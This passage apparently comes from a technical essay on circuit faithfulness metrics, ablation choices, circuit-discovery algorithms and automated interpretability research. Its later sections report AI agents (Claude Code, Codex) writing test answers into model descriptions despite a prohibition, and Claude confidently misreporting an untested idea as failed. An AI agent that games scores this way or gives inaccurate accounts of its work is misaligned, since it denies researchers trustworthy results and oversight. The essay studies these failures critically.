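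A method can also be designed to depend less on the replacement value. Some attention heads have little effect until others are ablated. In the indirect-object circuit, removing the three main heads that write the correct name lowers the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measures the effect of ablating each remaining head with and without the three main heads, and ranks the heads by how much that effect grows when the main heads are removed. The table shows the AUC for finding the eight backup heads.

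| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one head | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Increase after removing the main heads | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The stability likely arises because both measurements use the same replacement value, so some of the damage specific to that value cancels out. This stability does not solve the problem for faithfulness scores, because Gong and colleagues rank heads rather than estimate how much of a task a circuit performs. They also tested the four replacement rules on only one circuit.

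### Does the ablation define the question?

Miller and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores from different ablations can differ without contradicting each other, because the ablation partly determines the task. A researcher studying the indirect-object circuit should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take it as given that the answer is a name and want to know how the model picks the right one.

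This reply works well for the athlete example. The circuit produces 22% of the whole logit and 67% of the part that depends on the athlete, and both numbers are correct. The reply also explains the compiled model, where the extra edge belongs to the circuit only if learning a token's position is part of the task. But the question should also specify the reference inputs, because ablating with a mean over web text removes different information than ablating with a mean over prompts about athletes.

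The reply is weaker for zero ablation of real components. In the example, the output is a sum, so setting a term to zero removes its contribution. But if an attention head's output is normally close to 10, later layers may respond to zero as an unusual signal. The score would then combine the intended measurement with the effect of that response.

It does not explain the effect of averaging order at all. Dividing the averages and averaging the ratios use the same circuit, the same ablated activations and the same outputs. They differ only in how much weight each prompt receives. A few prompts at 10,000% can dominate the average of the ratios, so that average measures neither total performance nor performance on a typical prompt.

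A researcher who ablates with a mean over seven prompts per template is using it to estimate the mean over all such prompts. Because the score rises with the number of prompts, using few of them biases it downward as well as adding random variation. The remedy is to add prompts until the score stops changing.

Miller and colleagues accept that some other methodological choices have a correct answer. Researchers who define a circuit by its edges should ablate edges, and those who specify token positions should use them in the test. But they see no clearly correct choice between mean and resampling ablation. With the same reference inputs, both methods remove the same information, so a difference between their results is better understood as a sign that at least one of them disturbs the model in an unintended way.

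### Activations outside the usual range

Researchers often prefer resampling because every replacement is a value the component has produced, but the model may never produce those values together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

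This can raise a faithfulness score if, for example, a later neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) and pushes the model towards the right answer. Within the disc, x + y never exceeds 1.41, so the neuron never fires in the intact model, but at (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. The circuit's score then includes performance from a neuron that the model does not normally use for the task.

Mean ablation can also produce activations outside the natural range. If a model represents the months as points on a circle, their average is the center, which represents no month. Whether this distorts the faithfulness score depends on how later layers process that activation.

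Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range harmless if it does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior that the test does not measure. They found departures with all three common intervention methods they tested, but stress that this does not make the conclusions drawn from those methods wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two cases are difficult to separate because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Measuring the distance from natural activations is not enough to separate them, because that distance can be large in both cases.

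### Which Goodhart effects are involved

Activations outside the usual range create a risk of extremal Goodhart. The disturbance to the model becomes extreme, rather than the score itself. Replacing one attention head may leave later layers close to their normal state, but testing a circuit that contains 5% of a model means replacing the other 95%. A faithfulness score could therefore be informative for large circuits but less so for smaller ones. Researchers could test this on models with known circuits by shrinking the candidate circuit step by step and checking when the score stops tracking the overlap with the known one. If the score fails to track overlap even at the sizes researchers normally report, the failure would count as causal under the labeling rule.

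Choosing an ablation because it gives a circuit a higher faithfulness score is metric manipulation, a variant of causal Goodhart. In the athlete example, switching from zero to mean ablation raises recovered performance from 22% to 89%. Rerunning the evaluation with a new random seed would not reveal the problem, because the same ablation would give the same high score.

Three replacement values, nodes or edges, all or specific token positions, and two orders of averaging already give 24 versions of the score. A researcher who tries several and stops at a plausible result has selected among them, even without bad faith. Readers may not notice, since papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes. Choosing the ablation before seeing any scores prevents this selection,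 but a comparison between circuits can still be biased if an algorithm pruned one of them to score well under that ablation.

Averaging per-prompt ratios adds a regressional failure. A ratio whose denominator can come close to zero tends to have heavy tails, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that selecting for a high score can do harm when tails are heavy. A circuit could lead a comparison because of one prompt on which the full model scored the competing answers almost equally, and lose that lead on a new sample of prompts. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator largely avoids this as long as the full model performs the task well on average.

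## Circuits found by optimizing a faithfulness score

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit by hand and scored it afterwards. Discovery algorithms instead use the score to build the circuit, removing parts of the model as long as the score stays good. This saves a lot of work, but the algorithm can find circuits that score well without matching what the model does.

### Removing edges and learning masks

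Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which considers one edge at a time:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
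4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Step 4 compares each removal with the current graph, not the original one. Suppose ACDC removes an edge that raised the output slightly. Removing another edge that lowered it by the same amount then brings the divergence back down, so ACDC accepts that removal too. ACDC can therefore remove pairs of edges whose small effects offset each other.

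Other algorithms learn a mask, which assigns each node a number that determines whether it stays. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers at once to minimize

loss = task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, Subnetwork Probing, and plotted the divergence of each algorithm's circuits against their number of edges. This plot is the circuit version of the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, and algorithms likewise do better on it by finding small circuits with low divergence.

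Conmy and colleagues also ran the algorithms on reset networks, which could no longer do the task. Every algorithm scored better on the trained networks. But mask learning and a method that ranks attention heads by importance also made progress on the reset networks when used with zero ablation. They took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

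All the algorithms tended to miss "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. On the indirect-object task, ACDC never recovered these heads when the target was the logit difference, because removing them improves the score. When the target was KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes models built to have small circuits. Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

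They then learned a mask for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A node could be as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. They set each removed node to its average value over the training data. They searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

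At equal task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit also led to a correct prediction about the full model. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score because nobody had optimized the circuit to predict these mistakes.

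The team tuned the settings across 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, and results improved dramatically during tuning. After pruning, they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits, though they wrote that it was unclear whether this was principled.

### Is mean ablation good enough?

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test than mean ablation. It requires that researchers can swap any two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing, and that they can give an irrelevant node any value it takes on the training data, not just its average. The OpenAI team found the second requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They accept that full confidence in a circuit will ultimately need some version of causal scrubbing.

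They still argue in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that mean ablation loses little, and answer three objections:

- Mean ablation can produce activations the model never sees. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the removed nodes, and that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help.
- Its effect on the score is unpredictable. They reply that this adds variance but is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.
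- It may remove variation that the model needs. They checked for this by ablating the circuit itself.

The first two replies are reasonable for a circuit chosen without looking at the score. But a mask optimizer tries removing many sets of nodes and selects the removals that raise the score. Even if unusual activations lower the score in 99 cases out of 100, the search can select the one case where they don't.

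### A replication with unfaithful circuits

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some sparse models did on the third. The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched the models.

The first check used a nonsense task that the model does not perform. In the real task, the model continues a phrase such as "when Rita went out," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense task, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes at a similar loss. Circuit size is therefore some evidence of whether the model performs a task, but a small circuit with a low loss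 doesn't show that it does.

The circuits for real tasks also differed from the model's own computation. In an attention head, queries and keys determine which earlier tokens the head reads, and values determine what it copies. One head in the full model attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit leaves out how the model finds the name. It has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes fire strongly only on names, so an average over all tokens carries the same information.

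Other nodes changed roles after pruning. One fired negatively on female names in the circuit but positively on male names in the full model. Another node's activation distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

The clearest failure came from a version of the indirect-object task. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", matching the first name. The pruning prompts always used one male and one female name, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it was not relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached a loss below 0.15, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

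Part of the low loss came from the final layer norm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. Suppose the full model writes 10 units towards the right answer in a vector of length 50, a ratio of 0.2. If a pruned circuit writes 2 units in a vector of length 4, the ratio is 0.5, so its signal towards the right answer is larger after rescaling even though it was a fifth of the full model's before.

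Researchers can prevent this exploit by freezing the layer norm, so that the circuit's vector is divided by 50, as in the full model. However, freezing does not make the circuits faithful. In the replication, it made circuits much larger at the same loss. It also improved results on same-gender prompts for the larger of two models but worsened them for the smaller one. The researcher could not explain the difference and said it might come from lucky or unlucky settings.

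The researcher switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, mean ablation might have been more faithful, although its circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. An AI agent told to find smaller circuits at the same loss would have had the same reason to switch. The replication used small models and simple tasks, and its conclusion is about the pruning algorithm, not weight-sparse training.

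### Three nodes that cancel

A circuit can also pass by leaving out important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three nodes that contribute +3, +4 and −4, and the proposed circuit is the first node alone. Ablating the other two nodes sets their contributions to zero, which leaves the output unchanged at 3.

| Nodes removed | Output | Share of the full output |
|---|---|---|
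| None | 3 | 100% |
| +4 and −4 | 3 | 100% |
| +4 only | −1 | −33% |
| −4 only | 7 | 233% |
| +3 only | 0 | 0% |

The circuit has a perfect faithfulness score, since removing everything else leaves the output at 3. It also has a perfect completeness score, since removing the circuit leaves an output of 0. But removing only the second node, which the circuit leaves out, changes the output from 3 to −1, so the model gives the wrong answer.

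Whether the circuit is wrong depends on what it is for. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, discuss a similar model in which one node does the task and two others always output +1 and −1. They treat the pair as unnecessary and criticize the usual minimality score for failing to detect that both can be removed together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, would count both nodes as important because neither can be removed alone. The smaller circuit, without the pair, is enough to predict the output as long as the two nodes cancel. Counting both nodes as important is better for predicting what happens when someone edits the model or when new inputs stop the nodes from cancelling.

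Cancellation becomes more likely when an algorithm can choose among many nodes. With 40 nodes outside the circuit, it could remove any of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) sets, and many of them may have effects that nearly cancel. Arora and colleagues' near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement do not rule this out, because the example above passes both tests. However, they ranked neurons by estimated influence instead of optimizing a mask, so their method had less opportunity to find sets that cancel.

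A better replacement value does not solve the problem. Suppose the second and third nodes contribute 4s and −4s, where s is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Both contributions average zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are identical, and zero is also the constant that minimizes squared error. The first node alone still scores 100% with this replacement.

Causal scrubbing's second requirement can detect this cancellation if each removed node takes its value from a different text. Their values then sometimes add up to 8 or −8, giving an output of 11 or −5. This may be one reason the OpenAI team found the requirement so hard to satisfy.

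### Random and adversarial ablation

Ablating subsets of the nodes outside the circuit can also detect cancellation. If each of the two extra nodes in the first example is removed half the time, the output is 3, 3, −1 or 7 with equal probability. A test that penalizes every departure from 3 would detect the problem, but a test based on average output would miss it because the average is still 3.

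*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that uses random ablations of this kind. Its 2026 successor adds adversarial ablations, chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage. Both methods divide a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. The later method divided a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces.

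Given the text "The princess lost", this model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts responsible for this prediction, both with and without random and adversarial ablation. The table shows the probability of "her" under three tests of each circuit.

| Ablation during the search | Pieces kept | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
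|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other pieces | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial subsets | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit looks better than the full model and passes the random ablation test, but the adversary drives the probability of "her" below 0.0005. Searching with random ablation alone did not help much, since it produced a 14-piece circuit that the adversary also drove below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce "her" but do not suppress other pathways that would predict different words.

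Another prompt, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, provides evidence that doesn't depend on an adversary. Removing a group of attention pieces from the full model lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from a 158-piece circuit, with everything outside that circuit also removed, leaves the probability at about 1. The usual test would therefore have treated essential pieces as unnecessary. A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says these results cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

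The search for the 150-piece circuit used the same brief attack as the final test, so its 0.443 is an optimistic result. Nobody has established how strong the attack should be, and a stronger one might break even a good circuit by combining many small, meaningless effects. When Bushnaq and colleagues attacked their division of the whole model, the KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization to 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness is not desirable, and they require the attack to use the same choices across a batch of texts so that it cannot be tailored to one input.

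The adversary can also miss nodes that lower the right answer's score. In the three-node example, suppose the circuit keeps +3 and +4. The adversary can only remove −4 or leave it, so the output is 7 or 3, never below the full model's 3. An adversary that only minimizes the right answer's score therefore doesn't detect that −4 is missing from the circuit. This may explain why the 150-piece circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000 instead of 0.586. Measuring the divergence from all the model's predictions would penalize the omission.

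### Worst-case inputs

An adversary can also look for inputs on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits by pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each of the million pairs, it measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
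|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit often failed worst when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in those contexts. Seven of the ten worst cases for the documentation circuit shared one corrupted prompt, which contained an argument named "file" and shifted the circuit's prediction towards that word. The circuit for later years was more reliable, and its top prediction matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

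The maximum depends on how many inputs a researcher tries, so a high percentile is a more stable measure. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the kinds of prompts sampled, and their indirect-object prompts used only eight objects. They also paired prompts more freely than the original studies did, which makes the test harder and may explain part of the high averages. Sampling would have exposed the shortcut in the replication only if the samples had included same-gender prompts.

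### Consistency, specificity and transfer

Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs are barely specific to their task. They also tested consistency, meaning whether a circuit uses mostly the same parts on every example. With each of two discovery methods, they built a circuit for every example from the top 10% of nodes, then a task circuit from the nodes that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

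The task circuit covered a median of 89% or 78% of each example's circuit, depending on the method, when the nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs, but only about 4% when they were single neurons. But neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's. In one model, circuits made of SAE latents behaved much like neuron circuits.

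Li and Subramani also found that the choice of method could matter more than the task. At the level of heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined nodes, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. However, neither consistency nor specificity would be a safe optimization target. An algorithm rewarded for consistency could add components that every task uses, and low specificity may only mean that the model reuses the same components across tasks.

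Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens. The circuits came from five models and from groups of tokens that were common or rare in the training data. They differed between groups and between repeated runs but worked about equally well on every group. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

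Researchers can use the transfer test from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who ran each circuit on conditions it was not built for, to distinguish this harmless variation from the shortcut in the replication. The same team also found that the testing method can inflate a circuit's score. If researchers keep every outgoing edge of a node in the circuit, and not just the edges the algorithm selected, they test a much larger graph than the reported circuit, and accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher.

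### Which failures would survive a perfect ablation?

Several of these failures would still occur even if researchers had a replacement value that removed a node's information without disturbing the rest of the model.

| Failure | Label | Under a perfect replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Important nodes cancel | Causal | Remains |
| A shortcut works only on the pruning prompts | Causal | Remains |
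| The circuit omits nodes that oppose the answer | Causal | Remains if the target is task performance |
| The circuit solves a task the model does not perform | Causal | Probably remains |
| Attention patterns disappear or nodes change roles | Causal | Probably remains in part |
| The score includes edges outside the circuit | Causal | Remains |
| A researcher picks the ablation that gives smaller circuits | Causal | Disappears |
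| Layer norm amplifies a weak signal | Probably extremal | Shrinks |
| Identical runs select different nodes | Noise | Remains |

Most of these failures are causal because they occur at ordinary scores. The circuits that failed on same-gender prompts only had to reach a loss of 0.15, the same target the OpenAI team used. Rerunning the search does not remove the problem, since many of the 77 successful seeds had it too.

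The layer norm probably has a larger effect in smaller circuits, because removing a few nodes barely changes the length of the final vector, but removing nearly all of them can change it a lot. A better replacement value for the removed nodes would keep the length closer to normal, and freezing the layer norm removes the effect directly.

Noise also affects which nodes a search selects. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that two identical runs of mask learning on an image model differed on about 3% of nodes (roughly 2,200 of 74,160). This variation leads to regressional Goodhart when researchers keep the best of many runs, as the OpenAI team did when tuning over 256.

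Arguably, more of these failures are extremal, because the search also minimizes circuit size, and a circuit of 10 nodes is extreme even if its loss is ordinary. Researchers could test this by pruning the same model to circuits of different sizes, all with a loss of 0.15, and plotting their accuracy on same-gender prompts against size. If circuits of 100 nodes matched the full model's 81% and smaller ones scored lower, the extremal label would fit, and researchers could avoid the failure by accepting larger circuits.

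## Automated search for better interpretability methods

People still design the pruning algorithms that search for good circuits, but AI agents can now search for better methods too. They write code for a new kind of SAE, train it, read its scores and try again. They can test far more ideas than a human researcher. So far, the weaknesses they exploit have depended on how much of the test they could see.

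### Claude on a benchmark with known features

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026), Chanin describes asking Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise F1 and MCC on SynthSAEBench-16k. Claude worked in a loop of "research sprints". In each sprint it chose an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs (about 20 minutes each), and wrote a report. Chanin sometimes added or removed ideas in the instruction file.

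The best earlier SAE, a Matryoshka, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Claude made five changes that raised F1 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, and raised MCC to 0.84.

| Change | What it does | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling k | Training starts with more active latents and gradually lowers the number to the target | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
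| Cut gradients | Latents in a small Matryoshka dictionary ignore the errors of the mid-sized dictionaries but not those of the full one | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint |
| Refined encoder | The SAE corrects its first choice of latents | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Tilted loss | Badly reconstructed inputs count slightly more | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Latents that fire often move into the smaller dictionaries during training | Chanin |

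F1 and MCC are now both close to what seems possible with 4,096 latents. Classifiers trained with the true labels average an F1 of 0.974. To find a limit for MCC, Chanin trained a decoder on the true firings, which amounts to giving the SAE a perfect encoder. The resulting MCC was only about 0.87. An SAE this small gains from hedging, so Chanin doubts that MCC can go much higher without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

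Claude was less reliable at interpreting its results. In one sprint, a bug kept the new idea from being tested, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A benchmark score cannot reveal this kind of false negative, because the rejected idea never gets a valid score. Claude also kept building on its early successes and needed nudging to try something different.

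### How the refined encoder works

Before SAEs, researchers found sparse codes by repeated correction. The classical method, ISTA (iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), takes a fixed dictionary D and repeats

z ← shrink(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

where η is a step size and "shrink" moves every value towards zero and sets small ones to exactly zero. Each step compares the input with its current reconstruction and adjusts the latents to reduce the difference. Starting from z = 0, a single step has nearly the same form as an ordinary SAE encoder.

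ISTA can need many steps. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun proposed LISTA, which replaces ISTA's fixed matrices with learned ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that LISTA takes 10 to 20 steps to match what an accelerated version of ISTA achieves in more than 100.

Claude built a BatchTopK encoder with one extra step. In the notation used earlier for SAEs,

v = E(x − b) + c, and z keeps the largest entries of v

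v′ = v + 0.3 E(x − x̂), and z′ keeps the largest entries of v′

where x̂ is the reconstruction from z. LISTA assumes that the dictionary already exists, whereas Claude trained the encoder and the dictionary together.

For example, suppose latents A, B and C have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The encoder uses the same directions, and at most two latents can fire. The input contains A at strength 1 and C at strength 0.5, so x = (1, 0, 0.5).

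| Latent | True strength | First value | Correction before scaling | Value after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 0.89 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.65 |

An ordinary encoder picks A and B because B overlaps with A, even though B is absent. The reconstruction then overshoots in the directions A and B share and misses C. The correction lowers B and raises C, so the refined encoder picks A and C.

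Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that if two features overlap without being parallel, no encoder that reads each latent from one fixed projection of the input can compute the exact probability that the feature is present. The proof assumes independent features and normally distributed noise. It covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once their threshold is fixed. So there is a good reason for one correction to help, apart from any quirk of the benchmark.

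Using more than three correction iterations, a learned step size, or separate matrices for each step raised variance explained but made the latents track the true features less well. Chanin suspects that the SAE was exploiting correlations or superposition noise, as Matching Pursuit does.

The pseudocode in the post suggests another possible cause. From the second iteration on, it subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous error instead of from the input. When the reconstruction is good, the resulting "error" is close to the negative of the input, so the correction suppresses latents that should fire. If the code Claude ran contains the same line, the experiments with extra iterations did not test LISTA properly.

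Bart Bussmann, who helped develop Matryoshka SAEs, had run a similar experiment two weeks earlier and described it in the comments on the post. A group of Claude agents had found a different correction and reached an F1 of 0.989. For each active latent with value a and direction w, it computes

score = w·(x − x̂) + a‖w‖²

This score measures how much of the latent's direction remains in the input after subtracting the other active latents' contributions. The method switches off latents that score below a threshold, which removes about a third of those that fire. In the example above, B scores −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, so the method would drop B and keep A, which scores 0.64.

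An F1 of 0.989 exceeds the trained classifiers' 0.974, so 0.974 was not an upper limit. Those classifiers each use a single direction, while the correction also uses what the other latents have explained. But the method runs after training and leaves the decoder unchanged, so it cannot improve MCC.

### How much of the gain was noise?

One commenter, a co-author of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, since agents can try many more ideas than people. The paper describes how a Google DeepMind team designed probes using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It attributes a large early gain to "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to do better on the chosen metric. The commenter also pointed to an automated project by the researcher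 Andrej Karpathy to improve language model training, in which the last "improvement" was a change of random seed.

The worry is easy to quantify. If every change is useless, the nth result in a sequence is the best so far with probability 1/n. An agent that starts from a baseline and tests 200 useless changes will therefore record, on average,

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201 ≈ 4.9

improvements. Its log would look like steady progress.

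Chanin agreed that much automated research would be hill-climbing on noise, probably including some of this project. But Chanin argued that even if 90% of the results were noise, the rest could be worth the cost, because the agent is cheap to run and may produce a useful idea.

Seed noise cannot explain the main result, though. F1 rose by 0.09, while the variation between five seeds in the original benchmark was too small to see in the plots for most types of SAE. Seed noise could more plausibly explain minor changes, such as the tilted loss, which Chanin describes as a very small improvement.

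A more serious risk is overfitting to the benchmark. SynthSAEBench-16k is one random draw of features, correlations and hierarchies. Retraining the SAE with another seed leaves that draw unchanged, so a step size of 0.3 that happens to suit it will score best every time. Chanin suspected this had happened to some extent and planned to test the changes on a set of synthetic models with different properties.

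### Does the encoder work on language models?

Chanin's first attempts to transfer the changes to language models were inconclusive. The refined encoder seemed to break at a step size of 0.3, the best value on synthetic data. With smaller steps, Chanin could not distinguish any effect from noise, and SAEBench scores often moved in opposite directions. Chanin estimated that properly testing one change could easily cost over $1,000 in compute.

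In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, introduced BeFOND, an SAE that provides a stronger test of iterative encoders but uses a different method. BeFOND has no learned encoder. It starts with an estimated probability that each latent is active and revises these probabilities over several steps, so latents that explain the same part of the input compete with each other. It also rescales its training updates so that rare features are not learned more slowly just because they appear less often.

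On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered the true features better than the ordinary SAEs in the comparison, and its advantage grew with overlap. The table shows results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 524,000 latents in each SAE.

| SAE | Training tokens | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best ordinary SAE on each test | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
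| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Other iterative method | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

These are strong results because probing and RAVEL were among the most stable scores in Chanin's audit, and RAVEL also detects bad decoder directions. The small training budget may have hurt the ordinary SAEs, but the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 160 times as much data and still scored lower. Differences in probing accuracy were smaller with five latents. BeFOND also needs more computation for each input.

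Iteration alone is not enough to beat ordinary SAEs. The method in the last row also revises its latents step by step, but it learns its dictionary with a standard optimizer, and it scored below them. Vafaii and colleagues cite similar evidence from *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, where giving an SAE's existing dictionary an iterative encoder did not close the gap in feature recovery. So although Claude's idea of refining the encoder was promising, BeFOND's success does not validate the version Claude built.

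The failure at a step size of 0.3 fits extremal Goodhart best. Among earlier SAEs, such as Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, scores on synthetic data agree reasonably well with results on language models. Claude then tuned a new design until it scored higher than any of them, and the agreement seems to have failed at that point. However, the evidence for this comes from one researcher's informal tests.

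### Models that recite the answers

Claude had little opportunity to cheat on SynthSAEBench, where every SAE received a ground-truth score. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), however, the agents could read the test questions. These agents designed prediction models rather than studying neural networks. The models were meant to predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and location, and to be easy for another AI system to understand.

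The agents, Claude Code and Codex, edited a Python file that defined the model and the description it printed of itself. They received two scores for the model, one based on how its prediction errors ranked on 65 datasets and one for interpretability. The interpretability score was the share of 43 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly after reading only the printed description. For example, GPT-4o had to say what the model would predict for a given input. Singh and colleagues kept another 157 questions for a later check.

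The prompt prohibited writing the answers into the descriptions, but some agents did so anyway. Several models, most notably those from Codex at its highest reasoning effort, scored well on the 43 questions and much worse on the hidden ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that the descriptions often contained answers.

They still consider the score useful. With the suspicious models excluded, scores on the visible and hidden questions had a correlation of 0.65 across 228 models. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they excluded models for scoring much lower on the hidden questions, and removing such cases raises a correlation even if nobody cheated. They got better evidence by giving ten of the best models to AI agents that analyze data. On 13 datasets, the agents' average ratings from a language model rose by 8–73%, while directing the agents to existing packages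 of interpretable models made little difference.

Hidden questions may not reveal another shortcut. One of the best models, HingeEBM, makes predictions with a flexible curve for each input but prints an equation with a single slope for each. Singh and colleagues present this as a way to make the description readable, and it may be harmless where the curve is nearly straight. But the accuracy score then applies to the curves and the interpretability score to the printed equation. An agent could improve both scores while the equation becomes a less accurate description of the model's predictions. A test could detect this only by using inputs on which the equation and the actual predictions disagree.

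### Agents that search an SAE for concepts

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents could use an SAE without seeing the tests by which they would be judged. In each of 20 tasks, the agent must find the latent that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. It searches 131,072 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT by writing its own texts and seeing which latents fire on them. It then submits one latent, and the benchmark uses texts and prompts that the agent never saw to compare it with a latent chosen by experts.

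Three scores count equally. Rank compares how prominent the latent is among all latents on texts about the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

where r is the average position in the ordering by activation, and a low number is better. Equal prominence gives 100. Activation measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from similar and unrelated texts:

Activation = 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), or 0 if this is negative

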